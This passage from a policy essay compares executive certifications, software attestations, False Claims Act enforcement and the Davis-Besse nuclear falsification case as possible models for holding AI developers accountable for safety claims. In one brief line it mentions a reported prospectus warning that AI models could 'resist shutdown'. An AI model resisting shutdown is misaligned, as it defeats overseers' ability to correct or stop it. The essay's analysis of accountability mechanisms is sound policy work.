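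The Court held that a sincere but mistaken opinion is not in itself an untrue statement of fact, though it can contain one. For example, "I believe this model is safe because it failed every cyberattack test" includes a factual claim about the tests, which the words "I believe" do not protect.

A sincere opinion can also mislead by what it leaves out. Investors reasonably assume that a company has some basis for its opinion, so the company may have to disclose facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with this assumption. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagrees. But a company does not have to report every disagreement. If six lawyers approved a practice and one junior colleague had doubts, the company could normally leave out the doubts.

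By the same reasoning, "I believe this model is safe" would mislead if nobody had tested the model, or if the company's outside evaluator had concluded that it was dangerous. One engineer's objection might not make the statement misleading, but it could if she was the only person who had run the relevant test. The Court also said that readers must take account of hedges and context. An executive could therefore protect herself by adding that the February tests covered cyberattacks but not biological weapons, which would also make the statement more informative.

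*Omnicare* interpreted a civil provision of securities law that does not require proof that the company intended to deceive. In a criminal case over a false certificate, prosecutors would still have to prove what the signer knew.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes Anthropic's preparations in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a draft prospectus that reportedly warns that its models could "resist shutdown". If the sale goes ahead, the *Omnicare* ruling will apply to the opinions in the registration statement, and Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief will have to sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates for later reports, as the heads of Alphabet and Meta already do.

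These certificates protect investors, so they cover a model's dangers only as far as they matter to the company's finances. A risk of mass casualties would usually matter, since it could lead to lawsuits or a ban. But an executive could disclose everything investors need to know and still release the model.

### Proposals to copy the certificate for AI

A preprint, *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), proposes the most direct copy of the 2002 Act. It argues that the AI industry now resembles corporate accounting before the Act, in that companies know far more than outsiders, have reasons to exaggerate, report on themselves and are not required to undergo outside checks. It would adopt four main parts of the Act: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls.

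The preprint focuses less on catastrophic misuse than on people who trust chatbots too much, including users who died by suicide. It therefore also proposes requiring companies to disclose features that make a system seem human, and forbidding them to shift responsibility to an AI system by treating it as a legal person. The second rule suits certification well, because an officer could not excuse a false statement by blaming the model. The comparison with accounting is weaker for the harms themselves. It is harder to determine whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death than whether a company received $5 million, so an officer could not certify the answer with the same confidence.

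*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the idea a stronger institutional basis. It proposes a body for frontier developers similar to FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Most of the new body's board members would be independent. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form a standing committee with a direct line to the board. People who sign off on required evaluations might need a licence from the body.

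Licensing the employees who sign would address a problem that the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate does not. A chief executive may be unable to judge a technical evaluation, while the employee who understands it may be afraid of her boss. A licence would give that employee a reason not to sign falsely, because the licensing body could withdraw it without proving a crime. It would also be a credential that she could take to another employer if she refused to sign. Its effect would depend on whether other developers hired people who had refused.

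Thomas also proposes that companies deploying models whose weights anyone can download attest, under penalty, that they have not modified the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. This is a narrow statement about the signer's own conduct, so it avoids many of the difficulties of certifying that a model is safe.

New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would also require a senior officer's certificate. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes a bill that doesn't rely on one. Executives who violate its ban on superintelligent systems could go to prison for up to 20 years, whether or not anyone had lied about the development. Wilful false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley carries the same maximum sentence.

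### What accountants have and AI safety lacks

An officer can certify accounts with some confidence because American companies follow shared accounting rules, although competent accountants may still disagree about estimates. AI developers have no comparable rules for what counts as safe. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* criticized the Trump administration in June 2026 for restricting new models without seeming to know what standard would satisfy it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of becoming law. An officer could then certify compliance with requirements her company had not written, though they would cover how the company manages risk and might not specify how much risk is acceptable.

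Accounts also cover a period that is already over. On 20 October, a finance chief can certify what happened in the quarter that ended on 30 September. A claim that a model is safe, by contrast, is partly a prediction about how strangers will use it. But accounts contain predictions too, such as a bank's estimate of how many borrowers will default, and some claims about AI safety concern only the past. An officer can certify which tests her company ran last quarter and how many serious incidents it recorded, although passing a test may reveal little about how the model will behave elsewhere.

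Some parts of a developer's safety work change slowly enough for a quarterly or annual certificate. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly. A certificate about who can stop a release may stay accurate for months, while one about a model's current behaviour may not.

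In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give another reason to certify the company's practices. They argue that the law should regulate large developers as organisations, as it does in finance, because an AI system's risks come from the software and computing power around the model as well as from the model itself. They do not propose an officer's certificate, but section 302 already focuses largely on the organisation. Its fourth clause makes officers responsible for a system of controls that should still operate when the products change.

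The shortage of auditors is harder to solve by careful drafting. Accountants train for years and belong to an established profession, whereas most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Thomas estimates that an expert regulator would need to pay good AI engineers about $1 million a year. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They say that the top two are not yet feasible, and that auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. An AI auditor who signs a report, as the lead auditor in Illinois will have to, may therefore have to trust the company more than a financial auditor would.

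Listed companies pay their auditors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would likewise let developers pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. But a large accounting firm has many clients and can withstand losing one, while an AI evaluator may have only three or four possible customers.

Supporters of the analogy can reply that Congress required certificates in 2002, before the institutions to support them were complete. The Act itself created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors. The board issued its first detailed standard for auditing internal controls in 2004, when executives had already been certifying their controls for more than a year. Their personal legal risk gave them a reason to demand clear standards. Brundage and colleagues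 want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and an officer's certificate might create pressure to establish one.

This reply is persuasive about internal controls but less so about the accounts. In 2002 Congress was reforming an established profession. Accounting Today traces the modern standard audit opinion to the years after the 1929 stock market crash, when Congress also created the SEC. An executive who certified accounts in 2002 could therefore rely on decades of agreed practice, which an AI executive certifying a model's safety in 2026 would lack.

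The fifth clause of section 302 could be adapted to AI developers with the fewest additions. A developer's officers could certify that they had told the outside auditor and the responsible board committee about every significant weakness they knew of in testing and containment, and about every employee they knew to have falsified a safety record. Under the White House accord, the auditor and the committee should both exist by early 2027. The officers would still have to judge which weaknesses were significant, but they would not need an agreed definition of a safe model.

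## Suppliers' signatures on the US software security form

Sarbanes-Oxley certificates cover a company's accounts. Between 2024 and January 2026, the US government also required its software suppliers to sign a form about how they built their software, the Secure Software Development Attestation Form. It is probably the closest American precedent for an attestation about AI, because software, like AI, changes constantly and buyers can rarely inspect how the supplier made it.

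### From the SolarWinds attack to the form

In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many agencies used to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers used it to enter several federal agencies.

President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify practices for building secure software. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-22-18. It allowed an agency to use covered software only if the producer had first attested to following those practices. A second memorandum, M-23-16, amended the rule in June 2023 and gave agencies more time.

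The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the form and released it in March 2024. Agencies had to collect it for critical software from June and for other covered software from September. The full requirement lasted about 16 months.

In January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden ordered a system for checking the forms. Suppliers would have sent evidence to CISA along with their attestations, and officials could have referred failed attestations to the attorney general. President Trump cancelled those plans in June, before they took effect.

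### What the supplier signed

The chief executive or a designee had to sign the form, and the designee had to be an employee with authority to bind the company. Earlier drafts required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA finalizes secure software development self attestation form*. The change allowed a company to choose its head of security to sign, who would know more about the answers but have less power to delay a sale.

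GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), the version of the form that the General Services Administration used as the government's central purchasing agency, has the signatory attest "to the best of my knowledge" that the company consistently follows four groups of practices:

- It develops software in secure environments. Among other things, it keeps these environments separate, monitors access to them, requires more than a password to log in, and responds to suspected attacks.
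- It makes a "good-faith effort" to keep its source code trustworthy, including components from other companies.
- It records where its code and outside components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checks for vulnerabilities continuously and before each release, has a process for dealing with them, and lets outsiders report them.

A company could sign the form for one product, several products or everything it made. It did not have to state that the software was secure, so a later break-in would not in itself have made the attestation false.

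Some of the practices are easy to verify. An investigator can find out whether engineers could log in with only a password. Others depend on words such as "reasonable", "practicable" and "feasible", which let a supplier argue about almost any lapse. The knowledge qualifier also lacked the words "after reasonable inquiry".

The form dealt better with changes over time. The signatory also attested that the company would notify agencies if it stopped consistently using the practices, and the attestation covered future versions of the product until the company gave that notice. A similar duty to notify would suit an AI developer's continuing practices, but each new version of a model would still need its own tests.

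A supplier that could not attest to every practice could instead list the practices it did not follow, describe how it was limiting the resulting risks, and submit a "plan of action and milestones" for fixing the problems. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) gave the department's staff extra guidance on using these plans. As under the New York banking regulator's cybersecurity rule, a company with a known weakness could therefore disclose it instead of lying or giving up. But this disclosure created work for the agency, which had to ask OMB for an extension or waiver to keep using the software.

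An outside assessment could replace the signature. The assessor needed certification under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, or written approval from an agency official. The assessment had to cover every element in the form, and the supplier attached it and ticked a box. A supplier that could pay for an assessment could therefore avoid naming an executive who vouched for its practices, though the agency received more evidence than a signature alone would have provided. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, requires both an audit and an officer's certificate.

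### The withdrawal in January 2026

OMB ended the government-wide requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks. According to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the attestation had also created some uncertainty for contractors.

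Agencies may still choose to use the form. They may also require a supplier by contract to provide a software bill of materials (a list of the components in its product) on request. Each agency head remains responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network.

Vought was right that the form was unproven, but nobody has shown that it failed either. No official count of completed forms appears to be public, nor does any study of whether the requirement reduced vulnerabilities or break-ins. Such a study would be difficult because many suppliers already followed some of the practices, and the full requirement didn't last long enough to reveal much about rare attacks.

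The complaint about burden is harder to judge. The government estimated that completing a form, including gathering the necessary information, took 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is little for a company selling to a federal agency. The estimate did not cover adopting the practices, which would have taken far more work for a supplier that had not been following them. But the rule was meant to get suppliers to adopt the practices, so that work counts against the form only if the practices were not worth adopting.

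In its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), CISA justified the form by linking it to "secure by design", the principle that producers should build security into their products instead of leaving customers to fix the flaws. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes another aim, which is to give agencies a standard way to evaluate their suppliers. Without a common form, a supplier with twenty federal customers may have to answer twenty different questionnaires, which could be more burdensome than the rule Vought withdrew. His point about hardware is a reason to add a hardware form, but it does little to justify dropping the one for software.

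His objection about compliance is stronger, because the government never built the system for checking the forms. A buyer could not have told a company that improved its security from one that only signed. The main risk for a dishonest supplier was that someone inside the company would report it.

### How the False Claims Act punishes a false form

The form warned that providing wilfully false information could be a crime under the general federal law on false statements. Civil liability was probably the greater danger for most suppliers. The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or uses a false statement to get one paid. If a supplier won a sale with an attestation it knew was false, its invoices could count as false claims.

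The Act requires the supplier to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, or 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The Act also prohibits retaliation against such insiders.

Suppose an agency paid $2 million for software because of a false attestation. If a court found the software worthless to the agency, the damages would be $6 million, and an insider could receive between $900,000 and $1.5 million. If the software worked and the missing security was worth only $200,000, the damages would fall to $600,000. Missing security is hard to value, especially if nobody has broken in.

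The reward makes it more likely that someone will prove the lie, which a signature alone barely does. It also gives engineers a reason to speak up even if the regulator lacks the staff to check every form. However, the arrangement may be vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled, contrary to earlier rulings by other courts, that letting private people bring these cases is unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

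Two Supreme Court decisions determine how useful the Act is against a false attestation. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) began with the death of a teenage girl in Massachusetts. Unlicensed and unsupervised staff had treated her at a mental health clinic, which billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, without revealing that its staff lacked the required qualifications. The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes specific services and misleadingly fails to disclose that a material requirement was violated.

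But the Court called the materiality test "demanding". The government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. Judges must also look at how the government behaves. If it regularly pays in full despite knowing that suppliers have broken a rule, the rule was probably not important to its decision to pay.

Under this test, the government could have argued that the software form was material because agencies could not ordinarily use software without it. A supplier could have replied that agencies also accepted remediation plans and waivers, so the agencies would have bought the product anyway. The government's best answer would have been that it had to know about a weakness before it could demand a plan.

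The second decision, *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), concerned what a company must know to be liable. Under the Act, a company acts "knowingly" if it knows that a claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the risk. Pharmacies had reported higher "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes than the discounted prices many customers paid. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it as they did. The Court held that their liability depended on what they had actually believed when they submitted the claims.

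A supplier therefore could not defend itself by finding a convenient meaning for "reasonable steps" after the government sued. The same rule would matter if an AI developer's executives certified compliance with its framework to win a federal contract, while privately thinking the framework required a safeguard the company lacked. A plausible alternative reading devised later would not be a defense, though the ruling would help them if they sincerely held that reading when they certified.

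No False Claims Act case over the software form appears to have become public, but insiders file these lawsuits under seal, and courts may keep them secret for years.

### Three cybersecurity settlements

The Justice Department has used the Act against other false statements about cybersecurity, and announced these three settlements in 2025:

| Supplier | Statement in dispute | Settlement | Insider's share |
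|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP, a defence contractor | A security score of 104 out of a possible 110 | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines | That the software on its machines met cybersecurity standards | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, a university research contractor | A security score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system | $875,000 | $201,250 |

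MORSECORP reported its score to the Defense Department in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was minus 142, on a scale that runs down to minus 203. The company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after investigators subpoenaed it. The first score may have been an honest mistake, but the company's failure to correct it after the consultant's finding is much harder to explain. The case therefore supports a duty to update an attestation.

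In the Georgia Tech case, the government alleged that the campus-wide system did not exist and that the score was for a "fictitious" environment. The department would have learned nothing about the computers that handled its research, even from a correctly calculated score. An AI developer could similarly report tests of a well-protected version of its model while selling a different version to an agency.

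The case against Illumina rested on the company's claims about standards, which the Justice Department maintained were false whether or not any breach had occurred. This matters for AI because an attestation would fail its purpose if enforcement had to wait for a catastrophe. But settlements are weak precedents. No court decided that these companies had broken the Act, and a company may settle even a weak case against it to avoid years of legal costs.

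All three cases depended on comparing the supplier's statement with written standards that already existed when it was made. Most claims about AI safety still have no such standards to be compared with.

### "Unbiased" AI models

The form applied to software in general, so its wording covered many AI products sold to agencies. The practices it listed dealt with how a company protected its code and did not address how a model behaved. NIST published a supplement for AI developers in July 2024, but the form did not incorporate it.

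Six weeks before it withdrew the software requirement, OMB introduced different demands for AI suppliers. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to write two principles into new contracts for large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and must show "ideological neutrality". The memorandum carries out a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

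Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for users to report biased answers. For some uses, agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, or about any changes the company made to comply with the rules of another government, which includes foreign governments and seems to include American states. The memorandum does not require an executive to sign for any of this.

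Even so, the memorandum uses the vocabulary of the False Claims Act when it says agencies should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Its stated reason is to support cancelling the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation, but the same words would help the government argue that a false claim of neutrality affected its decision to pay. Under *Escobar*, the label would not be enough to settle whether the false claim was material.

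The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gives an example of such a contract. Since May 2026 the department has required a clause in which the supplier "warrants" that it developed and configured the system using reasonably designed processes to promote factual answers. A warranty can be stricter than an attestation, because a supplier can breach it through an honest mistake and owe the remedies in the contract. This warranty covers only the process, so a single invented answer does not breach it.

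The supplier must also test for political bias, for instance with "prompt pairs", which pose the same question about two opposing parties to see whether the answers differ. It must recheck its compliance every year. Both sides agree in the contract that compliance is a material condition of payment. If the supplier breaks the clause and doesn't correct the problem in time, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

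Neutrality is still a poor subject for a warranty or certificate, because honest reviewers may disagree about whether an answer on immigration or abortion favours one side. The department's demands for test results and notice of major changes are easier to enforce.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) took three attempts to write its own clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft would have banned foreign AI systems and made a supplier that broke the neutrality rules pay for removing its system, with no chance to fix the problem first. Companies objected strongly. The second draft, in June, replaced the ban with a preference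 for American systems and gave suppliers written notice and time to comply.

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections to the revised GSA clause, including to the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source models, as reported by Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. It now requires suppliers only to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A developer could therefore sell the same model to GSA and the Department of Energy but have a duty of political neutrality only under the Department of Energy contract.

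The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations in which a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. GSA was scheduled to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November. Formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

Most of the final clause concerns the government's data, but it also requires suppliers to state several facts. They must disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with foreign rules, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains. This apparently includes changes made to comply with the EU's AI Act. Suppliers must also report any security incident that may affect government data, and must do so within 72 hours of discovering it.

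A supplier has the same 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, but the period starts only when it has "actual knowledge" of the violation, which gives managers a reason not to look for one. The False Claims Act may weaken that incentive, since a supplier that deliberately ignores a violation while billing the government could still be acting knowingly under the Act.

A statement from subcontractors is the closest equivalent to the old software form. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that a supplier can use subcontractors' attestations, along with audits and security certificates, to show that it has checked the companies that handle government data for it. The supplier remains responsible even if it does not control the underlying model. A reseller offering an agency a chatbot built on another company's model therefore has good reason to ask that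 company for a signed statement.

These attestations resemble the sub-certifications that support a chief executive's sign-off on company accounts, but they come from another company, which may be much larger than the one asking. A small reseller has little power to make a frontier developer answer a difficult question. The clause does not appear to set standard wording or a minimum rank for the signatory, so the developer may be able to write its own statement and choose who signs it.

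## Engineers and managers who answered for technical assurances

Under the General Services Administration's AI clause, a small reseller may have to rely on a frontier developer's statement without being able to check it. In 2018 the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, similarly relied on a supplier's letter, and a regulator later fined him personally. In an earlier American case, juries convicted two employees of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio of misleading their regulator about inspections of the plant's reactor.

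### The nuclear rules on truthful statements

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires applicants or their authorised officers to sign, under oath or affirmation, any application to build or run a reactor, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Operators must also swear to their answers when the NRC demands information about a running plant. The NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* says the main purpose is to make signers more aware of their legal duty to tell the truth. The agency has kept the requirement in Part 53 of the eCFR, a newer set of licensing rules.

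A separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), requires whatever an operator tells the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It has no knowledge requirement, so an operator can break it by an honest mistake. It also covers records that the operator has to keep, even if the agency never asks to see them. If an AI law had the same rule, a developer could violate it by keeping a false test log, even before publishing a report.

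Operators must also tell the NRC within two working days about information with a significant implication for public health and safety. But an operator breaks this duty only if it has identified the information as significant itself. That gives managers a reason not to ask what a worrying report means, much as the "actual knowledge" condition does in the General Services Administration's clause.

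The rule for individuals requires more proof but covers more people. The eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* (1998) applies to an operator's employees, contractors, suppliers and consultants. It forbids them to submit information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. This includes information given to the operator or to another contractor, so an engineer can break the rule by lying to her own employer. California's ban on misleading safety statements, by contrast, applies only to the developer.

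### What Davis-Besse told the regulator

The Davis-Besse reactor sits in a steel vessel with a domed lid, or head, about ten feet across. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode the head if the water leaks. In 2001 a similar plant in South Carolina had cracks around its nozzles, which raised the possibility of a nozzle blowing out and releasing the coolant.

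That August the NRC asked plants at high risk to describe their recent inspections, and it wanted a full inspection by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in April 2002. A federal appeals court later described the events in an opinion attached to the NRC's *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice* (2010). One director testified that an early shutdown would have had "quite severe" consequences, including wasted fuel and a blow to morale.

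The company's past inspections had been poor. Technicians pushed a camera through small openings around the edge of the head but could not see the very top. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who directed the 1996 inspection, estimated that he had seen 50 or 60 percent of the head. He suggested installing access doors, but the company never did. By 2000, boric acid deposits blocked five of the openings. Workers loosened the deposits with hot water and knocked off chunks with bars, but left large amounts near the top.

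The company's letters to the NRC in autumn 2001 gave a much better impression. At trial, the government's expert counted the nozzles that were actually visible in the inspection videos.

| Inspection | Nozzles the company claimed to have viewed | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
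| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

The expert's count of nozzles that were visible at all was lower than the company's count in every year. That difference would remain even if the company argued that "viewed" did not mean "examined to the NRC's standard", a distinction its letters did not make.

The figure for 1996 mattered most because the company's calculation depended on that year's inspections. The company assumed that inspectors had found no leaks that year, so the earliest a crack could have begun was May 1996. In the worst case, a crack would take seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size, which would be in late 2003. The NRC could rely on this calculation only for nozzles that someone had seen in 1996. AI developers can make the same error if they base a careful risk estimate on a test that did not cover what they say it covered.

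The NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002, less than seven weeks past the original deadline. When workers inspected the head during the shutdown, they found five cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a football. Acid had eaten through the head's carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than 0.4 inches thick. They discovered the cavity by chance when one of the nozzles moved.

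### What Geisen and Siemaszko knew

Andrew Siemaszko, the systems engineer who had led the cleaning in 2000, wrote the first draft of the company's account. He claimed that inspectors had seen 95 percent of the nozzles that year. When Goyal questioned this, Siemaszko changed it to "majority" and later to 90 percent. After Goyal objected again, Rodney Cook, the contractor coordinating the response, deleted the number. The final letter to the NRC still included the statement that the narrow gap above the head did not impede inspection. The edits removed the claim that was easiest to disprove, but the letter left out how little the inspectors had seen.

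Siemaszko also prepared the table of nozzles for a later letter. *United States v. Siemaszko* (Gibbons, 2010), the appeals court's opinion in his case, recounts a dispute over a footnote claiming that inspectors had examined every nozzle in 1996. Siemaszko said that his manager and a compliance supervisor had dictated it. Goyal testified that he had told Siemaszko the claim was wrong. Goyal also said that Siemaszko told him "Licensing wanted 100 percent" in a telephone call after the company had fired them both.

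David Geisen was the engineering manager who told Siemaszko to prepare the table. In June 2001 he had approved a memorandum saying that deposits had impeded the 2000 inspection, and Goyal had sent him several emails about the problem. In October Geisen told the NRC on a conference call that inspectors had seen the whole head except for five or six nozzles. He later wrote captions for photographs that the company sent to the agency. In one he called the pictures "representative", although they showed far less acid than the videos did. In another he wrote that someone had "verified" that a deposit was not wet or active. Geisen testified that he had relied on his memory of a conversation with Siemaszko, who was repeating what someone else had told him.

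NRC staff also saw some of the videos, but Geisen controlled the playback. One official testified that Geisen skipped through the 1996 tape and declined to play the 2000 tape because it was "even worse". The official did not know whether Geisen had skipped the bad parts on purpose. Geisen said he had shown the whole 1996 tape. Evaluators of an AI model face a similar risk if the developer chooses which test records they see.

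Geisen mainly argued that he had trusted people with first-hand knowledge and had not known the statements were false. The judge told jurors that they could convict him if he knew it was highly probable that the statements were false and deliberately avoided finding out. Carelessness was not enough. The appeals court held that the evidence could support a conviction based on either actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance.

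When a manager has told subordinates to keep bad news from him, American prosecutors must still prove that he suspected the truth, so criminal law does not punish a manager who was simply too trusting.

### Signatures on the green sheets

Staff who had worked on or reviewed each letter to the NRC signed their approval on an internal cover document known as a "green sheet". The sheet worked like the sub-certifications behind a company's accounts. Geisen signed the sheet for the first letter on his own behalf and, two days later, for his supervisor, Steve Moffitt. He testified that his task was to check that the passages about the plant's design "sounded right" and that the appropriate people on his staff had signed.

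Goyal did not want to sign because he thought the letter exaggerated the inspections. He testified that he gave in after Siemaszko and Cook came to his desk and assured him that Siemaszko had seen the whole head. Nobody could tell from his signature that the one person in the group who had directed the crucial 1996 inspection had objected. Goyal would have found it much harder to give a false answer to a specific question, such as "Which nozzles did you see in 1996?", than to a question about whether he approved the letter.

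### The sentences and the question of blame

A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook in January 2006, more than four years after the letters. Prosecutors used the general law on false statements to federal agencies, which also forbids concealing material facts, and a law against causing someone else to commit a crime. Under the second law, an engineer who supplies a false draft can be guilty even if an executive signs the final document.

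A jury convicted Geisen on three counts and acquitted Cook. The judge, who called it a close case, sentenced Geisen to three years of probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service, and barred him from the nuclear industry during his probation. The sentence also included four months of home confinement, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). A second jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts. He received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine, and needed his probation officer's approval to work in the industry. The company agreed to pay $28 million and avoided prosecution, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*.

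The outcome is open to the criticism that junior staff took the blame. The company's executives had the most to gain from delaying the shutdown, but the three defendants were an engineering manager, an engineer and a contractor. In 2000 Siemaszko had placed a hold on restarting the reactor until workers removed the deposits. Geisen lifted the hold on the grounds that workers would clean the head before the restart, but they only partly cleaned it. Siemaszko later filed a whistleblower complaint against the company. Gibbons records an investigator's testimony that Siemaszko had admitted giving the NRC inaccurate information, and had said that the company considered him a hero and that he had received a $1,000 bonus.

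Moffitt, the supervisor for whom Geisen had signed, testified for the prosecution. He was one of four government witnesses who "were spared prosecution", in the words of the dissenting judge, Gilbert Merritt. Prosecutors had offered Geisen a similar deal, but he refused to admit that he had lied. Merritt would have ordered a new trial because the jury heard about the witnesses' deals but not about Geisen's refusal.

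Geisen asked the Supreme Court to take his case. In a brief published by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, his lawyers warned that the appeals court's approach to deliberate ignorance threatened thousands of mid-level managers who deal with government officials every day. In 2009 an NRC board reviewing a separate ban on his working in the industry had ruled in his favour because it was not persuaded that he knew the statements were false.

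The criticism is fair with regard to the executives, but it does not make the two men innocent. Both had received specific written warnings, which helps explain why prosecutors charged people at their level. Evidence that someone knew of a problem usually points to the people who handle the equipment and reports, while an executive who sees only the final letter can plausibly say that she believed it. A duty to list what she had read, like the one in SB 1047, would make it harder for her to rely entirely on her staff.

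### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain has tried to solve this problem in banking by deciding in advance which executive is responsible for what. Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to prove which executives were to blame for their banks' failures. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it.

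A person needs a regulator's approval to take a senior management job at a bank. The bank must submit a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, listing the parts of the business she answers for. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, she cannot easily claim that it was a colleague's job.

Conduct rules require most staff to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, duties that overlap with the Dutch bankers' oath. Senior managers have further duties, such as taking reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. A manager can breach this duty without lying or knowing that anything is wrong. But a failure in her area does not prove a breach, because she may have taken every reasonable step.

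Parliament originally went further, with a 2013 law that would have required a senior manager whose area broke the rules to prove that she had taken reasonable steps. Banks objected, and the government announced in October 2015 that it would drop the reversed burden of proof. Parliament removed it in May 2016, two months after the regime began. The regulator now has to show what the manager should have done and failed to do.

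### A supplier's letter at TSB

TSB had once belonged to Lloyds Banking Group and still rented its computer systems from it. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took TSB over in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he became TSB's chief information officer.

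According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, which depended on 85 other suppliers. TSB had no contracts with those suppliers and could not easily see how well they were doing.

Abarca was instrumental in TSB's decision to postpone the move planned for November 2017. Some services that TSB moved early had faults, and in October 2017 the board was warned that TSB still could not judge the risks in everything SABIS would provide. SABIS admitted that TSB might not be able to see enough of what the other suppliers were doing.

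On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the migration, SABIS asked four critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three had answered by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident about the migration. It acknowledged that some tests were unfinished but said "we feel comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth supplier replied on 10 April. All but one of the confirmations included caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

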